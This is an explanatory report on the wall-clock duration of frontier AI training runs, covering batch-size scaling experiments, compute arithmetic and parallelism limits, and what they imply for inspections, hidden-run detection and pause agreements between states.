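# Training duration and AI governance: inspections, racing and pause agreements

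## What sets the length of a training run

Training duration, or wall-clock time, is the calendar time from the start of an AI model's training run to its end. For the largest models it is usually weeks or months. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, puts leading systems at two to four months. This duration is more a choice than a necessity, because a developer with more chips can do the same arithmetic in fewer days. The limit on how far extra chips can shorten a run depends partly on money and partly on mathematics and engineering.

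The length of a training run matters for four areas of policy. Inspectors who want to check a declared run have to arrive before it ends. An agency searching for a hidden run has only until it ends to catch it in progress. States that agree to pause training need to know how soon a defector could finish a forbidden model. Finally, a law can set its threshold in total operations, operations per second or days, and the choice affects fast and slow runs differently. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed monitoring AI chips so that governments could verify compliance with such rules, from reporting duties to bans.

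### How a model is trained

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, used to predict what comes next in a text. The developer first collects and cleans data, mostly text from the internet, and cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the model predicts trillions of these tokens. After each prediction, the training software measures the error and works out which small change to each parameter would have reduced it. Pretraining produces a base model with broad knowledge that is not specialized for any particular task. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

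The software processes a batch of data, averages the resulting corrections and updates the parameters once. This is a training step, and the amount of data in the batch is the batch size. Many chips can share the work within a step by each processing part of the batch, but the steps must run one after another because each starts from the parameters the previous one produced.

The number of steps is therefore the number of training tokens divided by the batch size, a formula that *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) used to estimate training times. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the larger of the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 models trained on 5.5 trillion tokens in batches of about 8 million. This took nearly 700,000 steps, each lasting about four seconds when the model's 1,024 chips ran at full speed (own calculation). The Chinese developer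 DeepSeek trained on 33 trillion tokens in batches of up to 94.4 million, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). If every batch had been that large, the run would have taken about 350,000 steps, around half as many as Olmo 3 for six times the data (own calculation).

Developers often enlarge the batch as a run goes on. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) explains that early in pretraining the model is so poor that even a little data shows clearly how to update it, and a bigger batch uses more tokens for much the same result. Its developers doubled the batch three times, from 262,144 tokens to 2,097,152. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) documents a run in which the batch rose from about 1 million tokens to 24 million over some 2 trillion tokens of data. Bigger batches mean fewer steps and so a shorter possible run, but *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) notes from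 earlier work that learning slows above a critical batch size.

The developer periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model. Checkpoints protect the work against crashes, and anyone who holds one can test it or continue training from it. A training run can therefore be split across different times and places. For example, *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) used a published checkpoint of a small Olmo 2 model, downloaded along with the internal state of the training software. The checkpoint had been saved at step 1,907,359, and training continued on 16 chips for another 23,852 steps.

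After pretraining comes post-training, which makes the base model useful. Part of it is further training of the same kind on smaller, selected datasets. The other large part is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and training makes the better attempts more likely. A step of reinforcement learning involves more work than a step of pretraining because the model first has to write several answers to each problem, token by token, and the answers have to be graded before the update. Software can do the grading for mathematics or programming. In the four-chip project behind *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), writing the answers made reinforcement learning the most expensive stage.

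The later stages of training can add many days while using relatively little computing. Olmo 3 took about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of its reasoning model. The base model took roughly 47 of those days and post-training took 9, including five for the final reinforcement learning runs. After releasing the model, the developers let their best reinforcement learning run continue for another 21 days on 224 chips and published the improved result as Olmo 3.1. This extension used less than an eighth of the chip time of initial pretraining but lasted nearly half as long (own calculation). The end of a run is therefore partly a matter of definition. The definition matters more than it used to because recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from computing at the time of use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

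### The compute identity

The size of a training run is its total count of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Four quantities fix it:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak rate × utilisation × time

The number of chips includes only those used for the run, which can be fewer than the developer owns. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 chips in a cluster of 24,000. The peak rate is the speed the manufacturer advertises, in operations per second (FLOP/s). For Nvidia's H100, which this report uses as its unit of computing capacity, *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) lists a peak rate of 989.4 trillion FLOP/s, or about 10^15, for 16-bit numbers. The chip is about twice as fast with less precise 8-bit numbers.

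Utilisation is the share of peak performance that the run achieves. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend time moving data through memory, exchanging results and waiting for earlier calculations to finish. Even for a single chip doing nothing but multiplying large matrices, *Democratizing AI* (2025) measured only 90% of the advertised peak on one supercomputer and 65% on another. *Estimation*, a methods page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, gives 30% to 50% as typical for large distributed runs, and Erben and colleagues allow 20% to 60%.

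Olmo 3's larger model reached 41% utilization. *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports about 60% on H100s, which somewhat overstates utilization because the run used 8-bit arithmetic but the figure is a share of the chips' 16-bit peak. When the same project moved on to very long texts, the rate per chip fell to about a third of its earlier level.

Published utilisation figures also tend to exclude interruptions. At its stated speed, Olmo 3's initial pretraining should have taken about 36 days on the chips it had, but it took about 44 because of crashes, restarts and periods of slower running (own calculation from the reported token rate and chip counts). An estimate of a run's length based on such a figure will therefore be too short.

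One can also estimate the total compute without knowing the hardware, by multiplying the number of parameters used for each token by the number of tokens, and then by six. Erben and colleagues used this method for Llama 3.1 405B and got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% below a detailed count. Given this total and the chips in the data centre, one can solve the identity for time.

By the shortcut, training a model that uses 500 billion parameters per token on about 33 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 FLOP. The first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above this level was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected that there would be around 30 by the start of 2027. An H100 at 40% utilisation performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second, so a run of this size needs about 2.9 million chip-days (one chip working for one day). That takes 90 days on 32,000 chips and 29 days on 100,000.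 On a million chips it would take 2.9 days if nothing else slowed the run (own calculation, assuming a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s and the same utilisation at every size).

These figures vary a good deal with the assumed utilisation. On 32,000 chips, the run takes 121 days at 30% utilisation and 72 days at 50%. The million-chip case depends most on this assumption. If one of Olmo 3's batches were spread over a million chips, each chip would have about eight tokens to process before all the chips had to combine their results. Either the batch must grow, with the loss of efficiency already mentioned, or the chips will be idle most of the time. In both cases, hardware delays limit how short each step can be.

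### More chips, faster chips, better algorithms

Adding chips shortens a training run by splitting the same total FLOP among more of them. Faster chips save time without splitting the work further, so they are the easier option where a developer can get them. Peak speed rose from 125 trillion operations per second on Nvidia's V100 to 312 trillion on the A100 and 989 trillion on the H100. The 2021 Megatron-LM paper estimated that a very large run would take 84 days on 3,072 A100s. With both more and faster chips, the same number of operations would take a little over three days on 32,000 H100s at 40% utilisation (own calculation).

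Better algorithms lower the total computing a run needs. "Algorithms" is used loosely here to cover the design of the model, the choice of data and the training method. DeepSeek's smaller V4 model uses 13 billion parameters per token, compared with 37 billion for its predecessor V3.2, which cuts the computing per token to about a third. Its base version still beat the predecessor's on most of the benchmarks that *DeepSeek-V4* reports. The run doesn't necessarily shrink by as much, since a developer can use the saving to train on more tokens. *Olmo 3* gives a more direct example, in which improvements to its reinforcement learning methods and software made that stage four times faster.

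Developers have mostly used these gains to put more compute into each run, not to finish sooner. Epoch AI found that for leading models since 2018, the number of chips per run grew about 1.7-fold a year and the speed of each chip about 1.4-fold. If compute per run had stayed the same, run length would have more than halved every year (own calculation). Instead, runs lengthened about 1.5-fold a year, and total training compute grew roughly fourfold. A separate Epoch AI estimate for language models since 2020 puts the growth in run length at 1.4-fold a year. The length of past runs is therefore weak evidence of how quickly a developer in a hurry could finish one.

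### Renting and buying speed

A developer who rents chips pays more for a faster run only if utilisation drops or large batches make the run need more operations. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) calculates the bill as the price per chip-hour times the number of chip-hours, which is fixed for a run of given size and utilisation. At the $2 per H100-hour that *Olmo 3* assumes, the 10^26 FLOP run costs about $139 million, whether on 32,000 chips for 90 days or on 320,000 for nine (own calculation). This also makes the strong assumption that someone has 320,000 connected chips to rent out for nine days at the ordinary rate.

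A developer that buys its chips needs ten times the capital for ten times as many, however briefly the run uses them. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, while the training run used up $40 million in hardware value and energy. GPT-4 reportedly used about 25,000 chips, which puts the hardware cost at about $32,000 per chip, including servers and networking. At that price, the 90-day version of the example needs about $1 billion of hardware and the nine-day version about $10 billion.

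The buyer still has the chips afterwards. Under the depreciation rate that Cottier and colleagues use, newly bought hardware would lose about $80 million in value in either version, because a tenth of the time offsets ten times the chips (own calculation). The hurried developer needs $10 billion up front and enough other work to keep 320,000 chips busy from the tenth day on. A company that already runs a cluster of that size for its customers meets both requirements, and in a nine-day run it mainly gives up the other work those chips would have done in that time.

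## Experiments on how much time extra compute can save

A developer with ten times as many chips usually uses them to train with larger batches. Experiments show that, up to a point, a model learns almost as well from the same data when the batches are larger, so ten times the chips can finish in little more than a tenth of the time, with little extra total compute. Beyond that point, each further saving in time takes a growing amount of extra compute.

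### Why larger batches save steps

The ideal update would reduce the model's average prediction error, called its loss, over all text of the kind it is learning from. The training software calculates each update from only the current batch, so the update differs from the ideal one by chance, much as an opinion poll differs from an election result. Quadrupling the batch size halves the typical size of this difference.

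When batches are small, the random part dominates. Two small updates in a row then achieve little more than one update based on both batches, so merging them saves a step and wastes almost no compute. When batches are very large, the random part has nearly vanished and any two batches lead to almost the same update, so doubling the batch doubles the work of the step for very little extra progress.

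McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, derived a formula for how progress per training step depends on batch size. In their simplified model, a step with batch size B makes 1/(1 + Bnoise/B) of the progress that a step with an unlimited batch would make. Bnoise, the noise scale, is roughly the batch size at which the random part of the update is as large as the useful part. A step makes 9% of the maximum progress when the batch is one tenth of the noise scale, 50% when it equals the noise scale, and 91% when it is ten times the noise scale.

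### The trade-off curve

Averaged over a whole run, the formula becomes a relation between the number of steps S and the amount of data D that a model needs to reach a given loss:

(S/Smin − 1) × (D/Dmin − 1) = 1

Smin is the smallest number of steps that could reach that loss, however large the batch. Dmin is the smallest amount of data that could reach it, however many steps that takes. Since the data equals the batch size times the number of steps, multiplying out the brackets and dividing by S gives

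D = Dmin × (1 + B/Bcrit), where Bcrit = Dmin/Smin

Bcrit is the critical batch size, at which a run needs twice the minimum data and twice the minimum number of steps. For a model of fixed size, compute is proportional to data, so the middle column of this table also shows the relative compute (own calculation).

| Batch size, relative to critical | Data and compute, relative to minimum | Steps, relative to minimum |
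|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 11 | 1.1 |

Raising the batch size from a tenth of the critical size to the critical size multiplies the compute used by 1.8 and cuts the number of steps by a factor of 5.5. Another tenfold increase cuts the steps by a factor of only 1.8, while using 5.5 times as much compute.

In pretraining, using larger batches to take fewer steps saves time only if the number of chips grows with the batch. On a fixed set of chips, a batch ten times as large takes about ten times as long to process, and the run ends later because it needs more data in total. Even with ten times as many chips, each step takes the same time only if delays between chips do not grow.

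Suppose the 90-day run on 32,000 chips in the 10^26 FLOP example uses a batch one tenth of the critical size. With 320,000 chips and ten times the batch, it would take 16 days instead of the nine that perfect scaling would give, and the rental bill would rise from $139 million to about $250 million. Getting down to nine days would require 3.2 million chips and cost $1.4 billion (own calculation, assuming that steps take equally long in all three cases).

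McCandlish and colleagues tested the relation on tasks including image recognition, language modelling and computer games, and it fitted most of them well. The critical batch size ranged from 20 images for a simple image model to more than 10 million observations for the team game Dota 2, and it typically grew at least tenfold during training. The fit is more impressive than the theory behind it, which McCandlish and colleagues themselves say rests on "many unfounded assumptions".

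Later work has kept the curve but found problems with some of the other claims. The noise scale was attractive because a developer can measure it during a single run with little extra compute, but Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, found that it underestimated the critical batch size of two language models by several orders of magnitude. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, notes that the relation implies a best batch size of one. In practice, however, very small batches give worse models with the usual training methods. This flaw matters little to a developer in a hurry, since it concerns the slow end of the curve.

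### How the critical batch size grows

The critical batch size would be a serious obstacle to fast training if it stayed the same as runs grew. The most extensive evidence that it doesn't comes from the chip company Cerebras. For *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) trained about 400 language models with 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters, varying the batch size and the amount of data. They fitted a curve of loss against data for each batch size, then used the curves to estimate how much data each needed to reach the same loss. The results fitted the 2018 relation well except at very small batches.

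Two of their largest runs show the trade-off. A model with 3.3 billion parameters reached a loss of 2.169 after training on 76.5 billion tokens in batches of about 4.1 million. With batches twice as large, it needed 99.8 billion tokens to reach almost the same loss (2.170). The larger batch therefore took 30% more compute but 35% fewer steps (own calculation).

Across all their models, the critical batch size grew roughly as the square root of the amount of data and did not depend on the size of the model. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, had reached the same conclusion by varying data and model size separately. They trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters on web text. When they kept the data at about 3 billion tokens, larger models had almost the same critical batch size as smaller ones. When they kept the model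 at 302 million parameters and added data, the critical batch size rose.

Zhang and colleagues defined the critical batch size as the point where a run needs 20% more data than the minimum, rather than 100% more, so their figures are five times smaller for the same curve. After Bergsma and colleagues converted the figures, the two formulas agreed closely. The critical batch size grew as the 0.47th power of data in one and the 0.46th power in the other, although the projects used different text, training settings and methods of finding the data needed. Zhang and colleagues counted steps, not time, so the agreement covers only how much training a run needs, not how long it takes.

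Bergsma and colleagues' formula also fits an older case. Google originally trained BERT, an early language model, mostly with batches of about 65,000 tokens. A later project raised the batch size to 4 million tokens and cut training from three days to 76 minutes, but got no further speedup from batches of 16.8 million. The formula puts the critical batch size for that amount of data at about 12 million tokens.

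When the critical batch size grows with the square root of the data, four times the data doubles both the critical batch size and the minimum number of steps, which is the minimum data divided by the critical batch size. More chips can therefore process some of the extra data in parallel, but the largest runs need more and more sequential steps as data grows, whatever the batch size.

If the Cerebras formula held for a model that needs at least 33 trillion tokens, the critical batch would be about 170 million tokens, compared with 94.4 million in DeepSeek's largest batches, and the minimum number of steps would be about 190,000. At Olmo 3's four seconds per step, those steps would take nine days (own calculation). On this estimate, a developer with enough chips could still shorten today's runs of two to four months considerably before batch size limited further savings.

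That estimate extrapolates to 60 times as much data as the largest dataset in the experiments, and small differences between formulas become large at that scale. Schaipp compares published formulas for a related quantity, the batch size that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of data. In all of them, this batch size grows as a power of the amount of data, with exponents between 0.38 and 0.69. For 33 trillion tokens of data, they give batch sizes from 9 million to 170 million tokens (own calculation), so the nine-day estimate could easily be wrong by a large factor.

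Another reason for caution comes from Merrill and colleagues, who took saved checkpoints of two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and trained each checkpoint for a further 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes. They defined the critical batch size as the largest whose loss stayed within 0.01 of the losses at smaller batches. Over training, it started near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off at about 17 million tokens in both models. They were unsure whether this pattern could produce the square-root law. If the plateau also held in much longer runs, training on 33 trillion tokens would take about two million steps at the largest efficient batch (own calculation). DeepSeek's use of batches more than five times as large suggests that the plateau is not universal, though a developer may also accept some wasted compute to finish sooner.

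### Saving steps without much extra compute

A critical batch size that rises during training supports the common practice of enlarging the batch as a run goes on. Merrill and colleagues tested this on the smaller OLMo model by doubling the batch after 168 billion tokens and again after 503 billion. After 658 billion tokens in all, including a final stage with a falling learning rate (the size of each update), this run had used 43% fewer steps than a run with small batches throughout. Its final loss was slightly lower, at 2.543 against 2.549.

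Another run in the same experiment may be more relevant to a developer in a hurry. It used the largest batch from the beginning, which cut the number of steps by 75% and raised the final loss by only 0.002, to 2.551, on the same amount of data. The gradual schedule produced a better model, but it leaves most of a large cluster underused early in the run, when the batch is small.

Some evidence suggests that the schedule itself can be improved. In *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules*, Li, Bu and Xu (2026) derived the best way to vary the batch size for a given learning-rate schedule and tested it on models of up to 7 billion parameters. Their schedules made training 6% to 15% more compute-efficient than constant batch sizes did. A developer can use this gain to get a better model in the same number of steps or an equally good one in fewer.

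*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) also found that larger batches barely affected loss. It compared batches of 256,000 to 2 million tokens in runs on 10.4 billion tokens, with the learning rate tuned for each batch size. The best loss varied by no more than about 0.004, even though the largest batch took one-eighth as many steps as the smallest.

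The optimizer, the rule that turns the averaged corrections into an update, also affects the trade-off. In *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), the American company Essential AI compared the standard optimizer, AdamW, with a newer one called Muon. It trained models with 500 million parameters at 13 batch sizes from 128,000 to 16 million tokens, increased the number of chips from 8 to 128 as the batches grew, and measured the time to reach a given loss. This is one of the few experiments here in which adding chips actually shortened training.

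For any given number of chips, Muon reached the target loss sooner than AdamW, and for any given deadline it needed fewer chips, because it used data more efficiently. In tests on larger models, this relative advantage held steady or grew as batch size increased. To reach a loss of 3.2, models of 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters all needed about 2 billion more tokens with AdamW than with Muon. Better optimizers can therefore shorten the fastest possible run, even if chips do not improve.

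Model size also affects training time. Developers can reach the same loss with a large model trained on little data or a small model trained on a lot. Training on around 20 tokens per parameter takes the least compute, but Bergsma and colleagues calculated that smaller models trained on more data can get there fastest. Each step involves less arithmetic, and the additional data raises the critical batch size, so more chips can share the work. In actual runs with large batches, a model of 266 million parameters trained on 80 tokens per parameter took less time and less compute than a model of 610 million trained on 20.

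This result depends on how well chips can divide the work within a model. Bergsma and colleagues assumed that a model twice the size takes twice as long per step. When they instead assumed that every step takes equally long regardless of model size, large models trained on relatively little data were fastest. Real systems fall between these two assumptions, and the calculation leaves out communication delays and memory limits.

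### When developers repeat their data

All of these pretraining experiments assume a supply of fresh text. A developer that runs out has to train on the same text several times, which changes the value of large batches. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained models with 153 million, 474 million and 1.5 billion parameters on repeated passes through 1 billion tokens. For every batch size, she tuned the learning rate, the number of passes and a setting that discourages large parameter values.

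Smaller batches worked clearly better. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a validation loss (its loss on text kept out of training) of 2.977 with batches of 64 sequences, or about 262,000 tokens, compared with 3.124 at best with batches of 512. Batches below 64 also did worse. Min suggests that the randomness of small batches, a nuisance when data is plentiful, probably helps stop the model from memorizing text it sees repeatedly. With the large batch, the loss on the training text kept falling while the loss on new text began to rise.

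Min's improved recipe narrowed the gap in loss between the small and large batches but did not close it. It repacked the documents into new sequences on every pass and changed how the model stores its vocabulary. The losses fell to 2.946 for the small batch and 3.030 for the large one.

The small batch needs much more time to outperform the large one. Under the original recipe, its best result came after 20 passes, or about 76,000 steps, while the large batch peaked after eight passes, or about 3,800 steps (own calculation). Larger batches are therefore still better when the deadline comes before the small-batch run can overtake. In Min's example with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a larger batch on 64 chips gave the lowest loss when there was time for 8,000 steps. With time for 32,000 steps, a small batch on only 16 chips did better, and using more chips to enlarge the batch made the model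 worse.

Min also calculated that the ideal recipe for a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of unique text would require 214 passes and 340 million steps, which would take 22.6 years on 6,144 H100s. The total is about 9 × 10^26 FLOP, which 100,000 H100s could perform in 260 days at 40% utilisation (own calculation), but the ideal batch is too small to keep that many chips busy. Min suggests that spreading the model itself over eight times as many chips could make the run 3.75 times faster, but it would still take six years.

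Min calls the 22.6 years illustrative, and it is not a forecast. The figure is extrapolated from models at most a fiftieth of the size of the hypothetical one. The experiments also covered at most about 20 unique tokens per parameter, while the hypothetical model has over 140 (own calculation). In the experiments, the best results came with larger batches as the amount of unique text increased. The 22.6 years is also the time needed to get almost everything out of the data. A developer with a deadline would stop far earlier and accept a somewhat worse model.

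The finding still matters for how much training time a developer can save by spending more on chips. A developer with plenty of fresh text can use extra chips to save time up to the critical batch size and somewhat beyond. If it relies on repeated text, saving time this way lowers the model's quality, and adding more chips cannot fully make up for the loss.

### Larger models, capability and reinforcement learning

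The models in these experiments are small. The largest pretraining run used around 5.6 × 10^21 FLOP, and the 10^26 FLOP example is some 18,000 times larger (own calculation). The finding that the critical batch size hardly depends on the number of parameters makes this gap less worrying. However, the critical batch size does seem to depend on the amount of data, so the gap in data remains a concern.

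Most of the experiments also measure loss, but governments care about what a model can do. The two usually improve together, though a model with slightly lower loss may not be more capable. In Merrill and colleagues' comparison, the run with growing batches had the lowest training loss, but the run with small batches was better at predicting the correct answers to benchmark questions. The run with large batches throughout came last on both. Li, Bu and Xu's varying batch sizes, however, beat constant ones in 15 of 16 comparisons on standard language tests. Neither experiment tested anything like the advanced programming or scientific skills that an agreement on AI might aim to limit.

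Reinforcement learning has received much less attention than pretraining, despite its growing importance. The 2018 work studied it only in games, where the critical batch size tended to be larger for harder tasks. It was at least 10 million observations for the full version of Dota 2 and lower for a simplified one-on-one version. If the same is true of language models, training on difficult problems could make good use of very large batches.

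The best evidence on language models comes from the Chinese company Tencent. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used mathematics problems to train a model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. To score 77% on problems from a high-school competition, the model needed 120 updates with 128 problems per batch and eight answers to each problem. With 1,024 problems per batch, it needed only 15 updates and the same total number of answers, about 123,000.

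Larger batches then became wasteful, as in pretraining. With batches of 2,048 and 4,096 problems, the model needed 1.6 times as many answers to reach the target, which took 12 and 6 updates respectively. The true increase may be smaller, because the researchers tested the model only at intervals and it had already passed the target by the time they tested it. They also had to raise the learning rate along with the batch size. When they doubled the batch size without changing the learning rate, the model needed 67% more answers and the run took 42% longer.

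Increasing the batch from 128 to 1,024 problems cut the run from 11.9 hours to 8.4 on the same hardware. Chips that write only a few answers at once spend much of their time fetching the model's parameters from memory, and a larger batch spreads that delay over more answers. Li and colleagues did not test how much further additional chips would shorten the run. The fall from 120 updates to 6 suggests that they could, but the model still has to write each answer one token at a time, so increasing the batch size does not make a long answer quicker to write.

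## Engineering models of the shortest possible run

The experiments on batch size show how few steps a training run can take. The length of the run also depends on how short each step can be, which hardware limits because chips have to exchange results within every step. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) models these exchanges in theory, since testing the limits directly would take millions of chips. It estimates how large a run could finish in three months, and the same model can also be used to estimate how quickly a developer could finish a run of a given size.

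### Four ways to split the work

A language model is a stack of blocks, typically around 100 in a very large one. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph analyse a simplified version in which each block multiplies the numbers representing a token by two large tables of parameters, called matrices. These multiplications make up most of the arithmetic in a real model. In each training step, the data passes through the blocks in order, and the corrections then pass back through them in reverse.

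A developer can divide this work in four ways, and the amount of data moved between chips depends on the method. In the table, n is the number of parts, P the number of parameters, b the batch size in tokens, L the number of blocks, and w and v the two dimensions of a block's matrices.

| Method | What the developer splits | What the chips exchange | Numbers moved per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The batch | Corrections to the parameters, once per step | 2P(n − 1) |
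| Tensor parallelism | Each matrix | Partial results, within every block | about 8bL√(wvn) |
| Pipeline parallelism | The stack of blocks | Results handed from one group of blocks to the next | 2bw(n − 1) |
| Expert parallelism | The "experts" in each block, of which a token uses only some | Results sent to the chip that holds the right expert | 2bw(L − 1)(n − 1)/n |

Pipeline parallelism also leaves chips idle. If the whole batch went through the stack at once, only one of the n groups of chips would be working at any moment. The developer therefore splits the batch into m pieces that follow one another, which reduces each group's idle time to (n − 1)/(n − 1 + m) of the total. With eight groups, that is 47% for eight pieces and 10% for 64 (own calculation). A newer schedule eliminates the idle time if there are at least 2n − 1 pieces, but small pieces cause other problems.

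Large runs combine these methods. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a shorter account of the same model, gives the example of Falcon-180B, whose developers split the batch 64 ways, the stack eight ways and each matrix eight ways, using 4,096 chips in total. Combining methods reduces data movement because the number of chips is the product of the splits, while the data moved is only the sum of what each split requires. In a simple case with dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, a cluster 16 times as large should split the batch and the stack twice as finely and the matrices four times as finely.

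### Data movement and delay

Splitting the work more finely eventually makes the chips inefficient. Halving every side of a matrix multiplication cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data only to a quarter. With 8-bit numbers, an H100 can do about 300 multiplications in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its memory, so it is idle part of the time when it multiplies square matrices with sides much shorter than about 900. Links between chips are slower still. A developer can keep the pieces large by using a bigger batch or a wider model, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect neither to grow fast enough to keep up with the size of the largest runs.

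More chips still make the run faster past this point, though each one contributes less. Delay is a stricter limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured that an A100, the chip before the H100, needs at least 4.5 microseconds for even a tiny matrix multiplication. Allowing for the network as well, they assume 9 microseconds per multiplication. Each block needs two multiplications in sequence on the way forward and two on the way back, so a step through 100 blocks takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. The shortest possible run is then

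duration = (training tokens ÷ batch size) × 4 × number of blocks × 9 microseconds

A dense model trained with 10^26 FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter would have about 900 billion parameters and train on 18 trillion tokens. With batches of 4 million tokens, training would take 4.6 million steps and at least 4.6 hours (own calculation).

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph wrote a simulator to find where efficiency falls. It searches for the fastest way to divide a run across chips. For dense models trained for three months on H100s, utilisation falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain once the run reaches about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. Beyond about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, no number of chips can finish the run in three months.

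### The shortest run of a given size

Both limits grow with the square of the time allowed. In twice the time, a developer can run twice as many steps and so train on twice as much data. At a fixed ratio of data to parameters, the model can also be twice as large, so total compute quadruples. The efficiency limit also quadruples, because a model twice as large can keep twice as many chips busy and those chips run for twice as long.

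The shortest duration therefore grows with the square root of the run's size. We calculated these figures from the two limits for 90 days, keeping the batch size and the number of blocks fixed.

| Run size | Shortest duration at good efficiency | H100s needed at 40% utilisation | Latency limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 6 days | 450,000 | 5 hours |
| 10^27 FLOP | 20 days | 1.4 million | 15 hours |
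| 10^28 FLOP | 64 days | 4.5 million | 2 days |

If every chip ran at its peak, 180,000 would be enough for the six-day run.

A developer with enough chips can finish a run faster than the second column shows by accepting lower efficiency. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that when data movement is the bottleneck, utilisation typically falls with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. A million H100s would then finish the 10^26 FLOP run in about 3.5 to 3.8 days, instead of 2.9 with perfect scaling, and the rental bill would be only 20% to 30% higher (own calculation).

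The latency limit is a barrier, but no developer is likely to reach it soon. Finishing a 10^26 FLOP run in five hours would take almost six million H100s even if they all ran at peak speed (own calculation), and near the latency limit they would run far below peak speed.

Min's simulation of a 70-billion-parameter model suggests a higher minimum in practice. Splitting the model over more chips brought no gain beyond the 3.75-fold speedup. At that speed, a step still took more than half a second, over 150 times the 3.6 milliseconds above (own calculation). Her simulation is also illustrative, but it is based on ordinary training software rather than the best a developer could theoretically do.

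All of these durations are rough. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say their formulas locate the limits only to within a factor of 10 or 100 in run size, which the square root reduces to a factor of about 3 or 10 in duration. With the smaller error, the six days could be anywhere from two to 20.

### Batch size and model design

Batch size is the most important assumption. In both formulas, doubling it halves the shortest duration, as long as the developer doesn't need more data to reach the same result. The table keeps batch size fixed, but in the simulator it grows with the sixth root of the run's compute, from about 11 million tokens at 10^26 FLOP to 27 million at 2 × 10^28. Deeper models largely cancel out the time saved by larger batches, because each step has to pass through more blocks. Applying the simulator's rules for both batch size and depth increases the six days to about seven and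 a half (own calculation).

Newer evidence on the critical batch size suggests that runs could be shorter. Epoch AI reports that the formula from Zhang and colleagues raises the efficiency limit for a three-month run from 2 × 10^28 to about 3 × 10^30 FLOP. For the 10^26 FLOP example, the formula gives a batch of 30 million tokens, which would shorten the run from seven and a half days to less than three, on about 1.1 million H100s (own calculation). DeepSeek has already used batches three times that size. An older formula, from an earlier DeepSeek model, raises the limit to 3 × 10^33 FLOP, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider "rather optimistic".

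Larger batches weaken the latency limit further. If DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens were all processed in its largest batches, the 350,000 steps would take 21 minutes at 3.6 milliseconds each, or 16 days at Olmo 3's four seconds each (own calculation). Where a run falls between those two figures depends on how many chips the developer can get and how well they work together.

A developer in a hurry could also train a larger model on less data. With five tokens per parameter instead of 20, the same compute trains a model twice as large on half the data, which halves the number of steps if the batch size stays the same (own calculation). Epoch AI doubts that developers would use this method to train ever larger models, because it gets less capability from the same compute. This objection is weaker for a developer who cares more about finishing early than about cost.

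Most of the largest models today are sparse, meaning each token uses only some of the parameters. For sparse models on H100s, the simulator gives an efficiency limit of 7 × 10^28 FLOP, which corresponds to about three and a half days for a run of 10^26 FLOP (own calculation). The advantage over dense models depends on sparse models being able to use larger batches, an assumption for which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph had little evidence.

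### Newer chips and networks

The simulator gives a slightly lower efficiency limit for dense models on H100s than on the slower A100s, because arithmetic speed improved more than memory and network speed did. Making all delays ten times shorter would raise the H100 limit from 2 × 10^28 to only 10^29, and connecting every chip at the speed of the links inside a server would raise it to 4 × 10^29. Making both changes would raise it to 5 × 10^31, because when only one bottleneck is removed, the other soon limits the run.

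Nvidia has since moved part of the way towards the second change. The H100 servers in the model link eight chips at high speed. The newer GB300 system links 72 chips in one rack, according to *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026). For the similar GB200 system, *Zero-SM NCCL* (2026) lists 900 gigabytes per second in each direction inside a rack, but only 50 gigabytes (400 gigabits) per second for each chip's link to the outside. The outside speed is the same as the model assumes for an H100, although the newer chips compute about two and a half times as fast.

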